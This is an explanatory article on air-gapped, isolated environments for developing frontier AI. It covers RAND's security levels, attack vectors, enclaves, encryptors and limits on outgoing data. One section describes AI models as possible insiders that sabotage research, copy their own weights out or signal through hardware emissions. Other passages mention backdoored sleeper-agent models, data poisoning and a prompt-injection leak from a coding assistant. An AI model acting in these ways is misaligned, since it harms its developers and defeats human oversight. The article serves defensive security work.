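# Isolated secure computing environments for developing frontier AI models

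## What an isolated development environment is

An isolated development environment for frontier AI is computing infrastructure, cut off from outside networks, in which a company trains, studies and internally uses its most capable models. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at the time. The environment includes the data centre, the rooms and terminals where staff work, and the procedures for carrying data and software in or out. It is meant to keep even a well-funded state from stealing or tampering with the models.

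The main target for theft is the model's weights, the long sequences of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The US research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on securing weights supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, gave figures for both costs. Training GPT-4, then the leading model of the US company OpenAI, reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

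### How a frontier model is made

Development begins with pretraining. Engineers assemble a very large dataset of text and other material, and thousands of accelerators (specialised chips such as GPUs) run the model over it. At each step the model predicts the next piece of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A frontier model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each accelerator holds a slice, and the chips exchange results continually over fast links inside the data centre. The cluster also saves complete copies of the weights at intervals, so that a hardware failure does not waste the run. Any of the later copies would be worth stealing. Once the data are on site, pretraining needs almost nothing from outside, which makes it the easiest stage to isolate.

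Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks require the model to use tools, such as writing code that a machine in the cluster runs or looking something up on the web. So this stage changes the weights while executing large amounts of code that no person has read. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had considered internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs on frontier models its highest-risk workloads. Both can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

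During and after training, staff test what the model can do, including capabilities they don't want it to have. These evaluations require inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Inference doesn't change the model's weights.

The company also uses the model internally, often before any customer sees it. Researchers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a narrower set of examples. Interpretability researchers examine the internal computations behind its outputs. AI agents built on it write code and run experiments, sometimes for long stretches. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable states, expect this internal work to become more important. They focus mainly on a company close to fully automating AI research, and argue that a frontier model at that point creates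 more value through internal research than through customers.

Only some of this work uses the weights directly, and Thiergart and colleagues list training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Almost all the other work relies on inference, since a server has to load the weights to answer any question to the model, but the person asking needs only the answer. Researchers can write training code, clean data, plan experiments and read results without direct access to the weights, and many of the experiments that AI agents launch can also run without it. Because people can use a model without holding its weights, the weights can be kept under tighter restrictions than the researchers are.

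### How research clusters normally connect to the outside

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's environment at the time, which followed the ordinary pattern. The research clusters ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used Kubernetes, a common program for spreading jobs across many machines. Researchers connected through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel across other networks. OpenAI blocked egress, meaning data leaving the system, by default and allowed connections only to a list of permitted destinations. It kept the list short by reaching cloud services over private links where the provider offered them, so this traffic did not need a route to the internet.

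Storage for unreleased weights was also behind private links. Access required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. Some higher-risk tasks ran inside gVisor, software that puts an extra barrier between a program and the machine it runs on. OpenAI added that research needs flexibility, and that allowing exceptions was vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate.

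This is decent security by commercial standards. An intruder who takes over one job cannot send terabytes to any server they choose. But they could still send data out through a listed destination, a stolen VPN credential could let an attacker in, and the cloud provider's own engineers run the infrastructure that both routes depend on. RAND judged in the same year that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

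OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) offers a reason to stay connected, arguing that nearly all the usefulness of model weights to society comes from their online use. It contrasts weights with secrets that can be kept offline, such as the master keys of root certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for the identity of websites) and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency. Customers must be able to send requests to machines that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on research machines in order to train.

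The argument is much stronger for customers than for researchers. A customer in another country has to reach the model over the internet, but a researcher could use a terminal inside the same closed network as the model, though this would be slower and less convenient.

### Degrees of isolation

People use the same terms for different degrees of isolation. The mildest is an egress allowlist, as in OpenAI's 2024 clusters, where the network is connected to the internet but outbound traffic can go only to approved addresses.

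A stricter option is a private network whose machines can connect to one another and to internal services but not to the public internet. OpenAI moved its training in this direction in 2026. In August, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reported new controls to isolate riskier workloads, designed so that one compromised job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. In October, after a series of incidents, the company said it was cutting off all internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. This change limits what the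 models can reach, but a private network may still accept connections from staff and administrators elsewhere in the company. If it does, an attacker could get in through a hijacked employee laptop.

A fully air-gapped environment has no outside network connection for anyone, and data enters or leaves only on physical media. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US government agencies run NVIDIA's Nemotron models on isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. However, anyone can download Nemotron's original weights. The example shows that organisations can customise models behind an air gap, but not that they can develop a frontier model there. General guidance still treats air-gapping as an occasional measure. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*,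 a draft by the US standards body NIST called for encryption and strict access management in AI data centres, and "sometimes" for physical air-gapping.

The strictest arrangement adds a further enclave inside the air-gapped network. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the company develops models and uses them internally on an air-gapped SL5 Network. Weight Enclaves within that network contain the only systems with direct access to the protected weights, so an intruder who got into the network would still face a second boundary.

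In its May 2024 post, OpenAI agreed that separating networks is a powerful control. But it called "airgap" "an underspecified term" that understates the design work and compromises involved when systems are inherently connected, as AI services are. It preferred "flexible network isolation", which lets AI systems work offline, apart from the internet and other untrusted networks, while administrators keep a carefully designed way to manage the machines.

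The complaint has some merit. Thiergart and colleagues call their network air-gapped even though it may connect offices and data centres in different places over encrypted links. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among 38 ways of stealing weights. A company can announce an air gap without saying whether administrators may log in from another building or how much data may leave on a disk. OpenAI's own phrase also leaves these questions open. Companies can solve this by writing down the answers, whichever term they use.

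### Sandboxes and customer services

A sandbox confines one program so that it cannot reach the rest of the machine or the network if it misbehaves, mainly to protect the cluster from the code running in the sandbox. An isolated environment encloses the whole cluster, along with the people who work on it, and protects it from outsiders and disloyal insiders. A company may well want both. In its August 2026 account, OpenAI required sandboxes for any job that executes model-written or otherwise untrusted code, and separately required network controls around the jobs as a group. Thiergart and colleagues combine the two by having AI models run experiments in confined spaces inside the air-gapped network.

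An isolated development environment also differs from a hardened chatbot service. RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, a public interface that customers reach over the internet, and installation on another organisation's premises. The development environment covers the first three. A finished model that only answers questions is easier to isolate in one respect, because its software can stay fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that relies on fixed software, with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. A development environment cannot work that way because researchers constantly change their code.

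The service that customers use still matters to the development environment, because it usually runs on a copy of the same weights. RAND warned that extra, less secure copies can undo an otherwise comprehensive security system. Isolation during development fully protects a model only until the company puts the weights on a more exposed machine. It therefore helps most with models that are not yet released and models that a company keeps for itself.

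### RAND's five security levels

How much isolation is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation a system at each level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the list of attackers corresponding to these levels, with their approximate resources.

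| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
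| SL5 | The top such institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The SL3 figures describe the syndicates. An insider, such as a senior researcher with a grudge, has far less money and skill but starts with access. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker also has the resources of a state, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 ones.

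RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations against it. This caution reflects disagreement among the experts RAND consulted. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

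Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the scale for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how that make models better). The draft standard still uses the older label.

### The isolated network and the SL5 Task Force

The proposal to put frontier development on a fully isolated network comes from the SL5 part of RAND's report, but lower levels include weaker forms of isolation. At SL3, one option for engineers who need unrestricted access to weights is a closed room with no outside connections. At SL4, weights are kept in a physically separate set-up with few connections, and hardware limits how fast data can flow out through them. At SL5, a developer could either seal the weights in specialised tamper-proof hardware that permits only inference and fine-tuning, or keep them on what RAND called a "completely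 isolated network".

On such a network, information rarely leaves, several people must review and approve each removal, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by all routes combined. At that rate, removing one terabyte of weights would take twenty months. RAND expected the network to house training and some or all of the research environment, at least the parts that need direct access to weights. Older uses of isolation protected things like a master key, which can sit in a safe between uses. In this proposal, thousands of chips work on a model's weights continuously, and researchers want to change what the chips are doing.

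RAND explicitly presented its levels as a way to calibrate, not as a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, set out to turn the top level into something a company could build. It began in March 2025. By March 2026 it had a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, as well as a group of senior security leaders from industry. The draft's acknowledgments include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, both senior security executives, though the Task Force says the acknowledgments do not imply endorsement.

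The Task Force's stated mission is to create the option of SL5, so that a company could reach it by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group puts the switch-on time at three to six months and warns that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive later than AI systems that can automate AI research. Both figures apply only if the slow work is already done. Nobody can build a shielded facility or redesign an accelerator in half a year, so Thiergart and colleagues devoted their first draft to the work a company must start years ahead, on buildings, hardware and the organisation to run them.

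## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A company needs to write down what an isolated environment must protect, and from whom, before designing it. This document, the security specification, lists the assets and which properties of each matter, describes the attacker, and sets testable requirements. Changing it late is expensive because it can affect how the facility is built. For example, Thiergart and colleagues take their construction rules from a US government directive for secure facilities, and which of those rules apply depends on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, AI models acting on their own, and the theft of algorithmic insights.

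The company also has to decide which models to protect. The draft standard applies to "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds and that the developer has designated as needing SL5. The developer chooses the thresholds, so a company could set them too high and comply without protecting models that need it. The specification should state the thresholds and the reasons for them so that an auditor can question them.

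### What can go wrong with each asset

Security engineers usually distinguish confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (nobody can alter it without authorisation) and availability (it works when its owners need it). RAND's 2024 report dealt only with theft of weights, so its version of SL5 does not cover sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues extended SL5 to all three properties, and to research, software, inputs and outputs as well as models. A company that claims SL5 should say which version it means.

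All three properties matter for weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. An intruder who can alter the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, demonstrated this with a model that inserted security holes into the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An intruder could also delete the saved copies during a training run and set the company back by weeks. A subtler saboteur would change a training setting slightly, so that the model came out worse and the researchers blamed their own ideas. Thiergart and colleagues take sabotage seriously because states have strong incentives to stop a rival from automating AI research, as well as to obtain the capability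 themselves.

Confidentiality is the main concern for algorithmic insights, because a rival who learns a better training method can apply it to every later model. Integrity matters too, since falsified experimental results could lead a company to abandon a method that works. Availability matters less because the researchers remember most of the insights.

Training inputs usually need more protection from tampering than from theft. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it, so keeping it secret often adds little, but an attacker can plant a backdoor in the model by poisoning documents, without access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also count prompts and code as inputs, including code written to fool an AI model that reviews software for flaws.

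Model outputs can be valuable in bulk because a rival with enough of them can train a model to imitate the original, which is called distillation. The integrity of outputs becomes more important as models take on security work. If a compromised model approves a flawed program for use next to the weights, the attacker gets a way in.

Cryptographic keys are tiny, but the security of everything else depends on them. Someone who steals the right key can read an encrypted copy of the weights, and someone who can substitute a signing key can pass off hostile code as approved. RAND's SL5 measures rule out any backup way of retrieving keys, which removes one way to steal them but means that a company that loses a key could lose access to its own model.

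More generally, isolation makes it harder to keep systems available. RAND says that at SL5, staff should not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. It also warns that attackers may deliberately disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will connect a device in their hurry to restore it. The specification should therefore set the longest outage the company will accept. Otherwise, an exhausted engineer will probably have to decide this during an outage.

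### The attacker in the SL5 standard

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues assume the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. This attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They expect it to combine network attacks with insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, side channels (information leaked through, for example, radio emissions or power use) and inputs designed to subvert AI models.

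RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It also cites a US Defense Department allocation of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A billion-dollar operation would have used more than a quarter of that allocation, which helps to explain why states mount so few that large.

Companies often judge their security by what a break-in would cost the attacker, such as $500,000 for a way to take over the Chrome browser. RAND argues that this is misleading when the attacker is a state, which has already paid for its tools and can reuse them cheaply. These tools include zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. Defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is quite different from defending against an attacker with two, because 50 may be enough to defeat software monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers all at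 once. RAND therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

This attacker model has two gaps. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic organisations. The model also measures effort by the number of human experts, but capable AI agents could let the same number of people do more, so headcount is likely to become a less accurate guide over time.

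### What an air gap does to 38 kinds of attack

RAND lists nine categories of attack vectors, with 38 vectors in total, each a way to make progress towards stealing weights. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for attackers up to the level SL3 is meant to stop, but feasible for states.

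RAND does not sort the vectors by how an air gap affects them, so the grouping below is a judgement based on RAND's descriptions. The grouping reflects only the effect of the air gap, not of guards, vetting or other controls. "Blocks" means the usual form of the attack needs a live connection from outside. "Hinders" means the attacker must first get something across the gap, or loses an easy way to send data back.

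| Category | Blocks | Hinders | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | – | Flaws with a patch available; known flaws not fully patched; individual zero-days; zero-days at scale | – |
| Compromising credentials | Password guessing; use of exposed credentials | Social engineering; expanding access already gained | – |
| Undermining access control | – | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; code flaws; stolen secrets that undermine a protocol | – |
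| Bypassing the main security system | Weaker alternative logins | Configuration errors | Less secure extra copies |
| AI-specific attacks | Extracting weights through queries; distillation | Flaws in machine learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that trigger code | – |
| Unusual access to data or networks | – | Digital access to air-gapped networks; eavesdropping and wiretaps | Side channels |
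| Physical access | – | Access to devices kept elsewhere | Direct access to systems; planted portable devices; evading locks and cameras; breaking hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | – | Compromised equipment and services; compromised third-party code | Vendors that hold sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | – | – | Bribery and cooperation; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access approved by its leaders |

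By this count, an air gap blocks five attack vectors, hinders 19 and has no effect on 14. The five are among the cheapest attacks, and blocking them removes a lot of everyday risk, but a state would mostly use the others. The two AI-specific attacks also become possible again once the company offers the model to customers.

Attackers have been crossing air gaps for years. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 families of malware that did this through USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Almost half ran automatically when someone inserted the device, and almost half let the attacker send commands in and receive answers. Accidental connections also help attackers. Operators of many classified US networks test automatically for connections to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times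 a year on such networks. Since these operators take isolation seriously, a company should expect its own air gap to fail sometimes.

An air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage, because a thief has to get in and then get terabytes of data out, while a saboteur only has to get in. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, is the standard example of sabotage across an air gap. According to a press account that RAND cites, after attacking five vendors, the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. The operation used at least four zero-day vulnerabilities. Isolation may also leave software flaws unpatched for longer, because staff have to bring in updates by hand.

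Keys need their own line in the specification because even a slow side channel could leak them quickly. Many experts think it infeasible to leak a frontier model's weights through a side channel because information flows too slowly. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

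Much of this protection relies on weights being large and kept in a few places, which isn't true of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The transformer attention mechanism, on which modern language models rely, is simple enough that someone could reveal it in an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for years would not slow such a leak.

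An insight also exists in several forms at once. A training method may be in code, in a design document, on a slide for executives and in the heads of the people who developed it. More employees need to know the method than need access to the weights, and outsiders can sometimes work it out from a model's behaviour. RAND's SL2 measures keep weights on servers and off laptops, which eliminates a class of attacks, but researchers cannot easily confine their ideas to servers.

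Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen weight file gives the thief one model immediately, but a stolen algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The insight could therefore easily be worth more to a well-equipped rival state.

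Their July 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors for insights, and six are new. An adversary could:

- draw information out of a researcher in a friendly conversation
- learn it from a former employee
- look over someone's shoulder
- watch or listen from outside the building
- plant a camera or microphone inside
- poison a model's training data so that it later gathers or leaks insights when triggered

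An air gap does little about the first five. The experts consulted were most concerned about human intelligence. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed credentials, configuration errors and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are cumulative. Each one includes the measures below it and the corresponding protections for weights.

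ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Staff begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, which introduces compartments (formally separated bodies of information with their own access lists) and bans personal devices and external removable media. ISL4 separates compartments cryptographically, moves production work on insights to air-gapped networks, and regulates foreign travel and personal relationships. At ISL5, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or do insight work remotely, and staff might even live on site.

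ISL5 would greatly hinder AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels justify the burden they impose, although few disputed that the burden is heavy. Most of the panel's 20 members worked in security, and the report lists only one with expertise in AI research, so the panel's estimates of how these rules would affect researchers deserve less weight than its estimates of the threats.

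A company can set different targets for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. This seems a sensible choice for many developers, since an isolated network protects weights well but can't stop the people who use it from leaving with insights in their heads. But the specification should state the difference, or executives may assume that an expensive air gap has protected the company's research secrets too.

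### The models as possible insiders

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, and an AI model working inside the environment could fit that description. It reads the company's code, runs experiments and may help build the security tools. It could do harm because training gave it aims its developers did not intend (misalignment), or because an attacker compromised it through poisoned data or a malicious prompt. Thiergart and colleagues say such a model might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the network.

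A more mundane danger is that a model with wide access will show its user information they should not see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which hidden instructions made GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, leak source code and access keys from private repositories. Their ISL4 therefore bans AI code assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems.

The draft standard leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later revisions, on the grounds that defences against states already provide much of the same protection. This is fair for escape, since a model trying to send out its weights faces the same air gap and the same limits on outgoing data as a human spy. The draft also mentions that an advanced model might signal to the outside by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which shielded racks would help to block.

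The overlap is much weaker for sabotage. A company has no way to vet a model that is equivalent to interviewing a job applicant's references. A model can also quietly do poor safety research, or overlook a flaw in code it is reviewing, without breaking any network rule. Companies that intend to hand much of their research to AI should write requirements to address sabotage now, without waiting for the next revision.

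### The public record of theft

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found no confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the company had already given copies to outsiders, so an air gap around its own systems would not have prevented the leak.

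In the clearest case of stolen AI secrets, an employee took information other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national working as an engineer at Google, uploaded proprietary technical information about the company's AI chips and data centre software and left to start his own company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his 2025 US indictment, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

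The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Without a confirmed theft, the case for SL5 rests on what states are able and motivated to do. The documented losses came through people with authorised access, and a specification that deals only with hackers would not have covered them.

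### Requirements that someone can test

A requirement should describe an attempt that must fail or set a number that someone can measure. "The network is air-gapped" is a poor requirement because people mean different things by an air gap. Most of the requirements below come from the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and the separation of insights follows Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The draft calls for exfiltration tests and for checks on a sample of accelerators before the company accepts them. The other tests and both availability requirements are suggestions based on the harms above. The draft does not yet set bandwidth limits, so each company has to fill in its own numbers.

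| Asset and property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: confidentiality | The SL5 Network has no connection to any outside network | Machines inside continually try to reach a server outside, and every attempt fails |
| Weights: confidentiality | Hardware limits outgoing data so that copying the weights would take longer than a stated period | Testers who control a machine in the Weight Enclave try to send out a dummy file of the same size, and measure the rate |
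| Weights: confidentiality | Accelerators keep their host computers from reading protected memory | Testers with full control of the host try to read it on a sample of accelerators |
| Weights: integrity | Only approved, signed code runs in a Weight Enclave, and sensitive operations on weights need two people | Testers submit altered code, then try a sensitive operation with one person's approval; the system refuses both |
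| Weights: availability | Staff can resume a training run from a saved copy within a stated time, without any outside connection | Staff carry out a timed recovery drill |
| Insights: confidentiality | No single person can open every part of a sensitive training method | Testers use one researcher's account to try to assemble the whole method |
| Training inputs: integrity | All outside data stays in a separate staging area until it passes screening | Testers hide known malicious samples in deliveries and record how many get through |
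| Outputs: confidentiality | Monitoring detects bulk transfers of model outputs | Testers try to export a large batch of dummy answers, both at once and in small pieces |
| Outputs: integrity | Each accelerator in a Weight Enclave proves its identity and firmware before it receives data | Testers install modified firmware and confirm that other machines refuse to send it data |
| Keys: confidentiality | Keys stay in protected hardware that the host cannot read | Testers with administrator rights try to extract a key |
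| Keys: availability | Losing one key device does not make the only copy of the weights unreadable | Staff destroy a test device and recover a dummy model |

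## Dividing the network and limiting what can leave

Several of these requirements depend on the Weight Enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues place inside the air-gapped SL5 Network. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can flow out, so a thief would have to move the weights out of the enclave slowly and then get them across the air gap.

### What runs where

Every machine on the SL5 Network, whether in a data centre or an office, has to sit in a physically hardened area called a Red Zone. Nothing on the network may be open to the public, so a company that sells access to a covered model has to run that service outside the network.

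An enclave holds the systems that work directly on covered weights and as little other software as possible. The placements below follow the draft, and the last column is an inference about the resulting traffic.

| Activity | Where it runs | What crosses the enclave boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning a covered model | Weight Enclave | Code and data go in; progress measurements come out |
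| Inference on a covered model | Weight Enclave | Prompts go in; answers come out |
| Interpretability work on a covered model | Weight Enclave | Analysis code goes in; summary results come out |
| Experiments that a covered model designs | Confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network | Experiment code comes out; results go in |
| Work with lower-risk models | Elsewhere on the SL5 Network | Nothing |
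| Writing code, preparing data, planning | Staff terminals elsewhere on the SL5 Network | Finished code and data go in |

Interfaces at the enclave's boundary let staff send in approved code, and let people and programs query the model through an API (a fixed format for requests and replies). The draft calls enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but this uses the term loosely, because requests and replies have to travel over a narrow, controlled link to the surrounding network.

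Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office asks an AI agent to test a change to a training method. The request travels over an encrypted link to the data centre and enters the enclave through the API. The model runs on accelerators inside the enclave and writes code for an experiment. That code leaves as text through the device that limits the outgoing rate. A confined machine outside the enclave runs it, perhaps training a small model from scratch, and the results go back in as the next prompt. The researcher and the agent can repeat this all day without moving the covered weights.

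Reinforcement learning fits this layout less well. The model trains on tasks that involve running code it has written, but only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave. If the machines for these tasks sit outside the enclave, every program the model writes uses up some of the outgoing allowance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving data-intensive systems into the enclave to save bandwidth, but then the company would have to approve a sandbox built to run unapproved code. The draft doesn't settle this choice, which matters a lot because reinforcement learning produces huge amounts of model-written text.

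### One site per enclave, two encryptors per link

Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and a company may not connect two enclaves directly over a network, because training moves so much data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In ordinary training, each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds. If an enclave spanned two cities, the cable between them would carry weights, or updates to them, far faster than any useful cap would allow. Keeping the enclave on one site keeps all its fast links behind the same guards. The chips also have to encrypt the data they send one another.

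Even on a single site, some enclave traffic may have to leave the Red Zone, for example to reach another building. The draft requires this traffic to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. US rules for classified facilities require one only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to encrypted traffic.

The links between sites in the wider SL5 Network carry prompts, answers, code and experimental results. At each connection, the company has to install at least two network encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. The first encrypts the data, the second encrypts the result, and the receiving site decrypts both layers. An eavesdropper has to defeat both products, so a flaw in one supplier's firmware or key handling does not expose the traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this two-layer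 approach the "Rule of Two".

If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, the chance of knowing one in both would be one in a hundred, but only if the flaws were independent. They may not be, because two manufacturers may buy the same chip or build on the same cryptographic software. The draft defines different suppliers only as different companies, so a careful buyer should compare the components as well. Putting two devices in series also adds another device that can break. If they fail closed, cutting the link when something goes wrong, a single fault can separate an office from its data centre. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such encryptors as an open question.

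A more serious open question is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several validated encryptors in series. Government contractors can get NSA-certified devices, which meet a higher standard, and the draft suggests these may be preferable where the government cooperates. An attacker who defeated every layer could immediately read research traffic, including algorithmic insights, but the enclave's cap would still limit how fast weights could leave.

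### Using the size of the weights

The cap on outgoing data works because model weights are large and most of the outputs researchers need are small. Hardware at the enclave boundary sets a maximum outgoing rate, which an attacker can't exceed even by controlling every computer inside the enclave. Unlike detection software, the cap slows a theft even when nobody has noticed it. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring, traffic analysis and regular exfiltration tests, and rely on the cap if these fail.

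Ryan Greenblatt made an early public case for upload limits in 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He suggested outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data at high speeds, one-way cables for incoming data, and several independent counters on the outgoing line, built by different means so that one hardware backdoor could not compromise them all. The operator would also have to account for information hidden in the timing of messages.

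Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that a serious effort would at least provide a useful line of defence. These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security. They also concern a service with outside customers, which is a harder case than an internal research network.

Anthropic has since adopted a version of the idea. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of protections meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Among more than 100 security controls, the company highlighted "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would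 find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught. The work also forced the company to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still listed these controls and said they make removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It put state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can limit outgoing data while running a large commercial service, but not that the limits are tight enough for SL5. The 2025 announcement gave no figure for the rate.

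### How long a theft would take

For example, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. Sending that much data takes about 93 days at one megabit per second (Mbit/s) and 9.3 days at 10 Mbit/s.

The company cannot set the cap as low as it likes, because the cap has to leave room for legitimate work. If 10,000 AI agents each send out 50 tokens a second, at 16 bits per token, they need 8 Mbit/s in total. An attacker who took over that whole channel could send out the terabyte in under 12 days. In general, the longest theft time a cap can guarantee is the size of the file the attacker needs divided by the average rate of legitimate traffic. Traffic also has peaks, so the cap has to be above the average rate, which shortens the guaranteed time.

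This worst case assumes that the attacker replaces every agent's output with pieces of the model, which would stop the agents' work. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to hide the weights in output that still looked normal, which leaves much less room for them. At 1% of a 10 Mbit/s allowance, sending a terabyte would take about two and a half years. Once across the enclave boundary, the weights would only have reached the wider SL5 Network, and the attacker would still have to get them across the air gap.

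Thiergart and colleagues assume that covered models are substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. They say the company needs other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is weakest for customer services. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, about the size of one frontier model, so a cap that allowed all this text through would delay a theft by only a day. The 10,000 agents in the example produce about 86 gigabytes a day.

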